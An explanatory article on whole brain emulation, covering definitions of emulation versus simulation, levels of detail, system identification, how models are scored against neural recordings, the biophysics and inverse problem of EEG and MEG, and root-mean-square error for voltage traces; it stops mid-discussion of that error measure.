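# Brain emulation: how models are matched to recorded neural activity and how the match is scored

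## What is brain emulation, and what is it for?

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's activity by running the same internal processes that produce it. Emulating an entire brain is called whole brain emulation, a term the neuroscientist Randal Koene proposed in 2000. The idea appears in science fiction as "uploading". The first systematic plan, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford and set out what the technology would require. The work is still at an early stage, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay, Schons estimates that a well-validated model of a fruit fly or a larval fish could arrive within three to eight years.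 His optimistic date for a human brain is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years.

### Neurons, spikes and the data an emulation needs

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives input on branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along one long fibre, the axon. Pumps and channels in its outer membrane keep ions (charged atoms) unevenly spread between inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. At rest, the inside is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Inputs push this voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, more channels open, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within about a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon towards other cells.

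The axon meets those cells at synapses. At a typical synapse, the arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which opens channels in the receiving cell and so raises or lowers its voltage. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Most neuroscientists think this change, called plasticity, is the main way brains store memories.

Research in this field focuses mostly on spikes. *Toward Tractable AGI* (Koene, 2012) gives three reasons: the eye and ear turn light and sound into trains of spikes, muscles contract in response to them, and the strengthening of a synapse depends on which of its two cells fired first and how long before the other. A model that predicts spike times is therefore a sensible first target, though Koene treats this as an assumption that experiments still have to test. It does not hold for the worm *C. elegans*, the most thoroughly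 mapped animal, whose neurons communicate largely through smaller, graded changes of voltage.

Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into three capabilities: recording activity, mapping structure and running the model. In living animals, electrodes record individual spikes with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds to a few thousand cells at once. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons light up under a microscope, reaches about a million cells in the mouse cortex, but often at only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to separate spikes in many kinds of neuron. The widest coverage so far is about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons.

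Mapping destroys the brain, because researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one in an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, through which synapses. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, so the map alone doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each cell fires.

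To run the model, programmers write equations for each neuron and synapse, use the recordings and the map to set the numbers in those equations, and compute the activity step by step. Ideally, they also connect the model to a simulated or robotic body. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle for small brains. Schons attributes the difficulty to a lack of data, because even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, detailed versions often have millions, and experiments have determined few of them.

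### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, though the words are interchangeable in everyday use. They call a model a simulation if it mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation if it mimics the system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They borrowed the distinction from computer science, where an emulator is a program that mimics another machine by reproducing its low-level functions.

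They also give a formal version. Let the original system have a state $x(t)$, which might be a list of all membrane voltages and synaptic strengths at time $t$. An update rule $f$ takes the state and the input $I$ to the next state, and an output function $g$ reads off what an observer can see:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

The model has its own state $X$, update rule $F$ and output function $G$:

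$$X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), \qquad O(t) = G(X(t)).$$

The model simulates the original if, given the same series of inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It is an emulation if its dynamics also match the original's, meaning that $F = f$ up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs must be similar because the dynamics are shared, not because $G$ was cleverly chosen.

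The wording and the algebra of this definition do not quite agree. In words the tolerance applies to outputs, but the formula applies it to states, requiring $|x(t) - X(t)| < \varepsilon_1$ at every step. Taken literally, the formula would refuse the name of simulation to a model that gets every output right by different machinery, which is exactly the case the word exists for. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the version in words, and it is the more useful one. (Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow, strain any fixed tolerance, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard for them.)

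A toy neuron shows the difference between simulation and emulation. Suppose its voltage starts at 0, rises at each step by the size of the input, and on reaching 10 produces a spike and drops back to 0. With a constant input of 1, it fires every ten steps. A clock that ticks every ten steps gives the same output, so it is a perfect simulation for that input. If the input doubles, the neuron fires every five steps, but the clock still ticks every ten. A program that stores the voltage in different units, so that it counts to 10,000 in steps of 1,000, is still an emulation, because relabelling its states turns its rule into the neuron's. Recordings of the output at an input of 1 could not distinguish the clock from the program.

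Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different mechanisms could have produced the same text. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, make a similar point with weather forecasts. One forecast can extrapolate from the temperatures of previous days and another can compute atmospheric currents, and on an ordinary day the two may agree. Linssen and Koene expect the second, mechanistic kind to do better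 in conditions for which it was not adjusted.

A project's name doesn't always show whether it is building an emulation or a simulation. Stanford University is starting to build what it calls a digital twin of the human brain. The team wants to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans and magnetic recordings, collected from roughly 100 people over five years (*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, The Transmitter, 2026). Its scientific use and feasibility are still uncertain. A network that learns to reproduce such signals is a simulation unless its inner workings also correspond to those of the brain.

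A model that uses a brain's real wiring is not necessarily an emulation of that brain either. After the release of a connectome of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, many videos of virtual flies playing computer games appeared on social media. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." Most of those demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the best-known one acknowledged that it had been overtrained on a single song and made little use of what the fly was supposed to see. Much of the performance came from training added around the real connectome.

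### How much of a brain, and in how much detail

Sandberg and Bostrom grade success in brain emulation on a scale from 1 to 6. Level 1a is a parts list, which covers every kind of component and its properties. Level 1b is a complete scan, and level 2 combines the two into a database of one brain. Level 3, the functional brain emulation, is the first that runs, and it produces at least a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. Level 4 adds the full range of the species' behaviour and its capacity to learn. At level 5 the emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other, and someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. Level 6 is divided into filling a person's social role (6a), having subjective experience (6b) and being a continuation of the original person (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set aside 6a, 6b and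 6c because they are poorly understood and hard to test.

Showing that a model reaches level 3 requires comparing it with what brains of that kind generally do. Showing that it reaches level 5 requires recordings from several individuals, because the model must fit the individual it emulates better than it fits the others. A high score against that individual alone cannot establish this.

The roadmap's second scale concerns detail. John Fiala introduced it at the 2007 workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it:

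| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as units, linked by a map common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
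| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages across the cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins assemble |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where the assemblies sit in the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Also the random behaviour and position of each molecule |
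| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Further down the table, the physics is better understood but emulation requires more computation, and level 11 may never be feasible. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants tended to favour levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need parts of levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual's brain, while others thought it was level 5.

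Modelling can stop at any of these levels only if the finer ones can be ignored. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation, meaning that processes at one scale of size or time do not depend on the details of much smaller or faster ones. A laser has it, since a few equations for its light modes predict the beam without tracking atoms. A computer has it too, since it can be emulated bit by bit without modelling the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent water lacks it, because nobody can predict the large eddies without the small ones. The brain might have scale separation at the synapse, if a simple rule for the synapse's effect can replace its chemistry, or at a finer level, where concentrations can replace individual molecules.

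Whether the brain has a scale separation is an open empirical question, and whole brain emulation depends on the answer. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that the project would be infeasible without one. They also cite Houweling and Brecht (2008), who found that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decision. This awkward result shows that small causes can affect behaviour, but it concerns whole cells, which every model from level 4 down includes anyway. Asked about scale separation in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Koene answered "Yes-ish". He expects spike timing to be sufficient in many places and finer modelling to be necessary in some.

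For present-day work, it is more useful to ask what a model must contain to count as an emulation at all. The website of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that covers approximately all neurons, follows an accurate synapse-level connectome, and distinguishes cell types. Its neurons are at least point neurons, which have a voltage but no spatial extent, and it runs at the timescale of spikes. This puts the minimum at about level 4 of the table.

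A model can meet all five conditions and still predict badly. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against biological data. The five conditions also omit plasticity, so a model with frozen synapses would qualify even though it could never learn and would stay below success level 4. In his own essay, Schons sets a stricter standard that includes connections that change, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. He says no existing model has the full set.

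The report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons, but its website requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. From here on, "whole brain" refers to the website's stricter definition. No single-neuron recording has captured even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

### Who wants an emulation, and why

Most neuroscientists in the field want to use brain emulation to understand the brain. A faithful model would let them silence any cell, repeat any experiment and observe every variable at once, none of which is possible in a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom called emulation the logical endpoint of computational neuroscience, but they also argued that researchers could build one with little understanding of how the whole brain works, given a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change. On this view, researchers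 could build a working copy of a brain without learning any more about how it produces thought, and would then begin studying the brain through that copy.

The second motive is medical. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) describes virtual experiments on Alzheimer's disease, ALS and addiction, and early tests of whether new drugs are safe and effective. This aim favours more detailed models. Drugs act on receptors, channels or enzymes, and a network of point neurons contains few of these, so a model could qualify as a minimal brain emulation and still be useless to a pharmacologist.

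Others hope to preserve individual people. Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies and "digital immortality" among the reasons for interest, along with the economic upheaval that copyable workers would cause. Preserving individuals is the central purpose of the Carboncopies Foundation, which Koene founded. Linssen and Koene, who both work there, describe the emulation as a whole-brain prosthesis that would continue a person's memories and identity. They assume for the sake of argument that this is feasible, and whether the copy would be the same person is a separate dispute. Preserving a person requires success at level 5 at least. Schons expects the first emulations to fall short of that because researchers will have to pool data from many animals, which will produce a generic brain without any individual's memories.

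Some also hope that emulation would lead to AI that resembles people. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some supporters expect systems built on the brain's architecture to be easier to align with human values, and the Allen Institute mentions more efficient learning and lower energy use. Schons came to the subject because of alignment but has become less sure of that reason, given how fast AI is moving. On his timetable, a human emulation would arrive in the late 2040s, too late to influence AI systems already in use. He doubts that AI can shorten the wait by much, because the slow steps are chemical and physical work on tissue. He also estimates that an emulation of a human brain using the simplest model neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors and would still run slowly.

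### The problem of system identification

Koene took part in the 2007 workshop and was unhappy with the document it produced. He told Muehlhauser that it was not a roadmap, because it dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structure and did not address "system identification". His criticism has some merit. Sandberg and Bostrom listed three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. They did not include recording a living brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues now put first, and the chapter on validation is about a page long.

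System identification is an engineer's term for working out what an unknown device does from its inputs and outputs. Koene's 2012 paper explains how it would apply to neural tissue. One draws a boundary around a piece of tissue and treats it as a black box, then decides which signals crossing the boundary matter (spikes, say, and not heat). The task is to find a transfer function, a mathematical rule that takes the history of inputs to the output. A common form is the Volterra series. For a single input $x$, which might be 1 at moments when a spike arrives and 0 otherwise, it reads

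$$y(t) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i\, x(t-i) + \sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\, x(t-i)\,x(t-j) + \dots$$

Each $h_i$ is the effect of a spike that arrived $i$ steps ago, and each $h_{ij}$ is the effect of a pair of spikes beyond what the two would do separately. Fitting the model means finding these coefficients from recordings. Theodore Berger's laboratory did this for the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming new memories. The team recorded spikes from one part of it (CA3), fitted a model of the spikes that followed in the next part (CA1), and put the model on a chip intended to substitute for damaged tissue.

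Nobody could identify an entire brain in this way as a single box, so Koene proposes dividing it into many small ones. The connectome shows how the boxes are linked, and recordings provide the inputs and outputs of each. The size of the boxes sets the "stated level of detail" in the definition of emulation. Any function that fits the data will do inside a box, so each box is only a simulation of its piece of tissue. In the assembled model, the same signals pass between the same parts as in the brain, so it is an emulation down to the size of the boxes but no further. The method needs measurements about as fine as the boxes. If the recordings are coarser, many combinations of settings can account for the same data.

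Carboncopies' *Inverse Problem* describes emulation in general as an inverse problem, which means working back from observations to a model that would produce them. It acknowledges that the formal statement of this problem has received little attention. A connectome narrows the set of possible models but does not single one out, so researchers still have to fit models to recorded activity and judge the fit.

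### Held-out data, noise ceiling and baseline

Researchers have disagreed sharply over how to judge brain simulations. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to simulate a rodent brain, with IBM in 2005. When an IBM researcher began a competing simulation, Markram accused him of fakery. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* directed the same criticism at Markram, arguing that anyone can run a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and asking for proof. Scoring how closely a model matches recorded neural activity is a first step toward that proof, but a score of 0.6 could be excellent or worthless, and three points of reference are needed to tell which.

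One test uses held-out data, meaning recordings that the modellers did not use for fitting. A model with thousands of free coefficients can match almost any recording it was fitted to, including the noise, so its score on that recording shows how flexible the model is more than whether it is right. The test's difficulty depends on which data the modellers held back. Predicting the last minute of the same recording is easy, predicting responses to a new kind of stimulus is harder, and predicting another animal's activity is harder still. The clock in the earlier example would pass the easy test perfectly but fail as soon as the input changed.

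The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach. Show an animal the same picture twice and the same neuron will fire somewhat differently, so part of every recording is beyond prediction. Repeats allow an estimate of how large that part is. Suppose each response is the sum of a repeatable signal with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, independent from one repeat to the next. Two repeats then correlate at

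$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2},$$

and a perfect model, which predicts the signal exactly, correlates with a single repeat at $\sqrt{\rho}$. If signal and noise are equally large, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the ceiling is about 0.71. A model that scores 0.6 has then reached 85% of what is possible. Linssen and Koene recommend a relative of this check for any test of an emulation: split the test in two halves and see whether the halves agree. The estimate needs repeats, however. A freely behaving animal never lives through the same minute twice, and for recordings of that sort the ceiling is often unknown.

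The baseline is the score of a predictor that uses no model of the brain. It usually predicts the neuron's average activity every time or repeats the last measured value. Repeating the last value works surprisingly well for slow signals. If successive samples correlate at 0.95, repeating the last one scores 0.95 at one step ahead, so an elaborate model that scores 0.94 does worse than the baseline. Linssen and Koene also suggest comparing the emulation with surrogate models, which are variants of it with some setting altered. This can show whether a resource-intensive detail contributes anything.

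With both ends of the scale in hand, a raw score turns into a position between them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}.$$

With a ceiling of 0.7, a raw score of 0.6 normalizes to one half if the baseline is 0.5 and to five sixths if the baseline is 0.1.

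## What do recorded brain waves measure?

The meaning of a score also depends on what the sensor recorded. An electrode inside a neuron records that cell's voltage, while an electrode on the scalp records the summed effect of millions of cells. Most people call the rhythms in that sum brain waves. Both signals come from currents that cross the membranes of neurons, but most of the information about individual cells is lost by the time the signal reaches the scalp.

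### From a synapse to the scalp

Most of the signal starts at synapses on pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain). A pyramidal cell has short dendrites around its cell body and one long dendrite, the apical dendrite, that rises towards the brain's surface. *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* (Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch, 2012) describes the current that flows when an excitatory synapse on the apical dendrite becomes active. Positive ions enter the cell at the synapse. Charge cannot build up inside, so an equal current leaves the cell elsewhere, much of it near the cell body, and flows back to the synapse through the fluid outside. The point where current enters the cell is called a sink, and the points where it leaves are called sources.

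A sink and a source some distance apart form a current dipole. Its strength is the current multiplied by the distance it travels inside the cell, so a weak current along a long dendrite can count for more than a strong one confined to the cell body. For a cell with many currents $I_k$ crossing the membrane at positions $\mathbf{r}_k$, Næss, Halnes and colleagues (2020), in *Biophysical modeling of the neural origin of EEG and MEG signals*, compute the total dipole as

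$$\mathbf{p}(t) = \sum_k I_k(t)\,\mathbf{r}_k.$$

Excitation near the top of the cell and excitation near the bottom produce dipoles of opposite sign. When Næss and colleagues spread 400 excitatory synapses evenly over a model neuron, the contributions nearly cancelled, although the cell was receiving plenty of input. Inhibiting the cell body drives current in the same direction as exciting the top of the dendrite, so the sign of a wave does not show which of the two happened.

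A fine electrode in the tissue picks up many cells at once. In uniform tissue of conductivity $\sigma$, a current $I$ at distance $r$ from the electrode adds $I/(4\pi\sigma r)$ to the potential. The potential is the sum of these contributions, and its slow part is the local field potential (LFP). *LFPy*, a paper on software for this calculation, puts the differences in potential between points in the tissue at only about a hundredth of the voltage across a membrane. Strong fields can still slightly alter the firing of the cells inside them.

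Close to a cell, the potential depends on exactly where each current crosses the membrane. Farther away, sink and source largely cancel, leaving the dipole's potential, which falls with the square of the distance. Næss and colleagues measured how quickly the detail disappears by replacing a model human neuron with a single dipole. For two positions of the synapse, the errors were 40% and 76% at the surface of the cortex, but only 1% and 8% at the scalp. An EEG electrode therefore records almost nothing about a cell's shape beyond its dipole.

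The signal still has to cross a layer of fluid, the skull and the skin. In the head model that Næss and colleagues used, bone conducts electricity one-twentieth as well as brain tissue, and the potential shrinks about a hundredfold between the cortical surface and the scalp. The signal also spreads sideways, and Buzsáki and colleagues estimate that a single scalp electrode combines activity from at least 10 square centimetres of cortex.

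The same currents produce a magnetic field, which MEG sensors measure outside the head. The field is typically 10 to 1,000 femtotesla, at least tens of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. Skull and skin distort magnetic fields much less than electric ones, so MEG can in principle locate a source to within 2 or 3 millimetres. That precision depends on assumptions about the sources because of the inverse problem.

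### Why synchronous cells dominate

Dipoles add up only if they point the same way at the same time. Those of pyramidal cells point the same way because the cells' apical dendrites are parallel. Cells whose dendrites spread in all directions produce fields that mostly cancel at a distance. Alignment alone isn't enough. The cerebellum has a very regular structure, but Buzsáki and colleagues note that it generates very small fields because its cells work locally and are seldom active at the same time.

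A rough calculation shows how much timing matters. Suppose $N$ cells each contribute a signal of size $a$. The total is $Na$ if they act in step, but typically only $\sqrt{N}\,a$ if their signs vary independently, because the contributions mostly cancel. In a patch of a million cells where 1% act in step and the rest act independently, the 10,000 synchronous cells contribute $10{,}000a$, about ten times the roughly $995a$ that the other 990,000 contribute together.

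Spikes from different neurons do not add up well because they are so brief. According to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*, an electrode beside a neuron records a spike of tens to hundreds of microvolts, but the spike lasts less than two milliseconds. It also has a positive and a negative phase, so spikes that overlap only partly tend to cancel. Synaptic currents last longer and overlap more easily.

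Næss and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a model of a rat pyramidal cell that can also produce calcium spikes, slower pulses in the dendrite that last tens of milliseconds. The ordinary spike drove a peak membrane current of 45 nanoamperes at the cell body, compared with 0.3 nanoamperes in the dendrite during a calcium spike. But the ordinary spike's current stayed near the cell body, while the calcium spike's current spread over much of the cell. They then summed 1,000 copies of the cell's dipole, shifting each randomly in time by about 10 milliseconds. The summed dipole's peak was 6.6 times larger when the cell had produced a calcium spike as well as ordinary ones.

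EEG has little apparent relationship to the firing of individual neurons. Even when recorded inside the tissue, a large wave can accompany strong spiking, moderate spiking or none, because inhibition can enlarge the wave while preventing the cells from firing. This is a problem for brain emulation, which usually tries to reproduce spikes first. Implanted electrodes can partly help, since Buzsáki and colleagues regard the LFP's power above about 100 hertz as an indirect measure of nearby spiking.

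Estimates of how many cells it takes to produce a measurable signal differ a hundredfold. *A Multimodal Perspective on the Composition of Cortical Oscillations*, citing Murakami and Okada, gives 50,000 synchronous pyramidal cells, or perhaps only 10,000. *Practical Fundamentals of Clinical MEG Interpretation in Epilepsy* gives about one million for an ordinary response to a stimulus. Næss and colleagues estimate that 20,000 perfectly synchronous calcium spikes would produce a detectable EEG signal of about 10 microvolts.

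Much of the disagreement comes from how much each cell is assumed to contribute. The threshold of Næss and colleagues corresponds to a total dipole of about 10,000 picoampere-metres. A calcium spike contributes about 0.5 picoampere-metres per cell, which gives their figure of 20,000 cells. In their network simulation, the average deep pyramidal cell contributed about 0.1 in response to input, so the same threshold requires 100,000 cells. The clinical estimate is 20,000 picoampere-metres from a million cells, or 0.02 per cell. On any of these figures, a single neuron contributes far too little to detect at the scalp.

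### The forward model

A brain model produces currents or spikes, whereas a sensor produces volts or teslas. The calculation that gets from one to the other is the forward model. Because the fields of separate currents add, it takes a simple form:

$$\mathbf{y}(t) = L\,\mathbf{s}(t) + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(t).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the sensor readings, $\mathbf{s}$ lists the strengths of the current dipoles at chosen places in the brain, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is noise. The matrix $L$ is the lead field. Its entry $L_{ij}$ is the reading at sensor $i$ when source $j$ has strength 1 and all the others are off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in EEG, the noise from eye movements and blinks can be 10 to 100 times larger than the brain's own signal.

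To compute $L$, researchers build a model of the head from MRI scans, assign a conductivity to each tissue and solve the equations for current flow. They can avoid most of the computation by using a theorem called reciprocity, which says that swapping a current source and an electrode leaves the measured potential unchanged. They then only need to simulate a current injected at each electrode and record the field it produces throughout the brain. The New York Head, a freely available model based on scans of 152 adults, comes with $L$ already computed.

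The amplitude of a simulated EEG depends on the head model. Næss and colleagues ran the same simulated brain activity through a realistic head model, the New York Head, and a simpler one made of four concentric spheres. The resulting waves had the same shape over time in both. Moving the activity from one part of the cortex to another changed the waves' amplitude considerably in the realistic model but hardly at all in the spheres. If a simulated EEG has the right rhythm but the wrong amplitude, the error may be in the head model rather than the simulated brain activity.

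Point neurons have no length, so they cannot form a dipole, and a network of them has no EEG of its own even if it meets the definition of a minimal brain emulation. Næss and colleagues ran a network of about 80,000 point neurons and stored every spike, then delivered those spikes as synaptic input to compartmental models with realistic branches and calculated the EEG from the currents in those models. The result depends partly on branches and synapse positions that were added in the second stage and had no effect on the network's activity. A model built from compartmental neurons avoids this step. *BlueRecording* describes computing EEG and LFP directly from the Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex, which has 4.2 million detailed neurons.

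### Why the inverse problem has no unique solution

The inverse problem runs the other way, from the readings $\mathbf{y}$ back to the sources $\mathbf{s}$. Consider two sensors above three sources in a row. The left sensor picks up the left source at full strength and the middle one at half strength, and the right sensor mirrors it:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

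If the outer sources are active with strength 1 and the middle one is off, so that $\mathbf{s} = (1, 0, 1)$, both sensors read 1. They also both read 1 if only the middle source is active, with strength 2, so that $\mathbf{s} = (0, 2, 0)$. A model could therefore put all the activity in the wrong place and still match these sensors perfectly, even without any noise.

The difference between the two patterns, $(1, -2, 1)$, gives a reading of zero at both sensors, so any multiple of it can be added to any solution without changing the data. Such silent patterns must exist whenever there are more unknown sources than sensors, and real recordings have far more of them than this example. A high-density EEG cap has perhaps 128 electrodes. According to *ASCT*, a guide to analysing MEG and EEG, source models typically use 10,000 to 30,000 dipoles, each with three components. With 128 electrodes, even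 a model with 10,000 dipoles has 30,000 unknowns and at least 29,872 independent silent patterns.

Adding sensors helps only up to a point. Neighbouring electrodes register nearly the same blurred potential, and some currents produce no magnetic field outside the head. In a perfectly spherical head, for example, MEG cannot detect a dipole pointing straight out towards the scalp, however many sensors it uses. EEG can, which is one reason to combine the two methods.

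Researchers get a single answer by adding an assumption. In the example, choosing the fewest active sources gives $(0, 2, 0)$. Choosing the smallest sum of squared strengths, another common rule, gives $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. If the true strengths were $(1, 0, 1)$, neither rule would recover them. Good assumptions, such as that the sources lie in the cortex and align with its pyramidal cells, narrow the choice considerably, but the resulting map is still partly a product of the assumptions.

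Mixing at the sensors can also make brain regions look connected when they aren't. Buzsáki and colleagues describe two neighbouring dipoles with different orientations whose fields reach distant electrodes. If the timing between the dipoles changes, the signals at those electrodes can become more alike, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that the regions beneath them have begun to communicate. Even knowing every dipole would not reveal which cells and synapses produced it, since different circuits can generate the same activity.

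### Recording methods compared

Other methods avoid some of this ambiguity by recording closer to the cells. The table compares them, mostly using figures that Zanichelli and colleagues compiled in September 2025. MEG's time resolution and coverage come from Buzsáki and colleagues, and its cell count is the range of estimates given above.

| Method | Cells per sensor or image element | Time resolution | Coverage | Use in living people |
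|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch clamp (a glass pipette sealed to the membrane) | One, or part of one | Under 0.1 ms | One or a few cells, for minutes to hours | No, only in tissue from surgery |
| Implanted electrodes | One to several for spikes, many for the LFP | Under 0.1 ms | Hundreds to a few thousand neurons | Yes, in surgical patients and implant trials |
| Voltage imaging | One | About 2.5 ms in mice | Over 300 spiking neurons in mouse cortex, tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish | No |
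| Calcium imaging | One | About 30 ms to 1 s | Up to about a million neurons in mouse cortex | No |
| EEG | Millions | 1 to 4 ms | Mainly cortex near the scalp | Yes, for hours or days |
| MEG | Roughly 10,000 to a million acting together | About 1 ms | Mainly cortex near the scalp | Yes, with little movement |
| Functional MRI | Tens of thousands per cubic millimetre | About 10 s | Whole brain | Yes, lying still |

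Functional MRI is the only one of these methods that covers the whole human brain, but it measures neural activity indirectly, through blood oxygen. Active neurons use oxygen, and the blood flow that replenishes it rises and falls over about ten seconds. The scanner may take an image every one to three seconds, but more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image. Newer scanners have reduced the image elements to about half a millimetre, but the blood response is just as slow. *Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations* describes the relationship between these blood signals and neural activity as poorly defined.

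In people, recording single cells requires implanted electrodes, because voltage and calcium imaging generally need genetically modified neurons and a clear optical path to them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used Neuropixels, a thin probe with hundreds of recording sites, during surgery on eight patients. They isolated up to about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. That is roughly one in 860 million of the brain's 86 billion or so neurons. Implants such as Neuralink's, which has 1,024 electrodes, stay in place for much longer but also sample a tiny region. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the trade-off between resolution and coverage fundamental, and expect that nobody will ever record a whole human brain cell by cell. Any test of a whole-brain human model must therefore rely mainly on population signals.

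### What a match at the scalp constrains

The network of Næss and colleagues illustrates how little information such signals contain. The team computed the network's EEG twice, once by adding the contributions of all of its about 80,000 cells at their own positions, and once by replacing the three populations of pyramidal cells with a single dipole at the centre. The two traces were indistinguishable. The inhibitory cells' dipoles averaged out, so these cells affected the EEG only through their influence on the pyramidal cells.

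This was a simulated patch of cortex about a millimetre across, but recordings from monkeys suggest the same thing. *Resolving the mesoscopic missing link* measured currents across the layers of macaque cortex during a visual search task and reduced each cortical column, a narrow vertical group of cells, to one dipole. The EEG predicted from these dipoles had the same spatial pattern that earlier studies had reported.

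If one dipole can replace a population of cells, any change that preserves the population's total dipole moment leaves the EEG unchanged. Two cells could swap their entire histories of activity without affecting the EEG. A total of 10,000 picoampere-metres could come from 20,000 cells contributing 0.5 each or from 100,000 contributing 0.1. For a population of $N$ aligned cells, the EEG determines one weighted sum of their activity at each moment and leaves $N - 1$ independent combinations undetermined, even if the analyst knows where the population is.

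EEG and MEG can still rule out many models, because input that reaches a model's pyramidal cells at the wrong time, at the wrong depth or with the wrong degree of synchrony changes the summed signal. They can also help to set quantities such as the average strength of input to a layer. They are much less useful for emulating a particular person, whose memories presumably depend on which synapses are strong. Shuffling those strengths among the cells of a population could erase a memory without affecting the match to the person's EEG, as long as the population's average activity stayed the same.

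## How is a simulated voltage trace compared with a recorded one?

A voltage trace is the most direct record of what a single neuron does, and most model fitting starts with one. In the usual patch-clamp experiment, a researcher injects a known current into a neuron (often a constant step lasting about a second) and records the voltage. The modeller then injects the same current into a model neuron. This gives two long lists of voltages, and a score reduces the difference between them to one or a few numbers. The score also shapes the model, because the fitting program keeps whichever parameter values improve it. A score that measures the wrong features will therefore produce the wrong model.

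### Root-mean-square error

The simplest score is the root-mean-square error. For a model trace $x$ and a recorded trace $y$, each with $n$ samples, it is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2}.$$

Root-mean-square error works well while the voltage stays below the firing threshold and changes slowly, but it fails once there are spikes. Suppose a 100-millisecond recording is flat except for one rectangular spike, 100 millivolts high and 1 millisecond wide. A model that never fires is wrong by 100 millivolts for 1% of the time, so its error is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 100^2} = 10$ millivolts. A model that fires a perfect spike 2 milliseconds late is wrong by 100 millivolts for 2% of the time, once where the spike should have been and again where it is, so its error is about 14 millivolts. The model that never fires gets the lower error, even though the other model's only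 mistake is the 2-millisecond delay.

In this example, a flat line has a lower error than a trace whose spike is more than half a millisecond off. The error stops growing once the two spikes no longer overlap, so a spike 50 milliseconds late gives the same 14-millivolt error as one 2 milliseconds late. A fitting program that moved the spike from 50 milliseconds late to 2 would not reduce the error.

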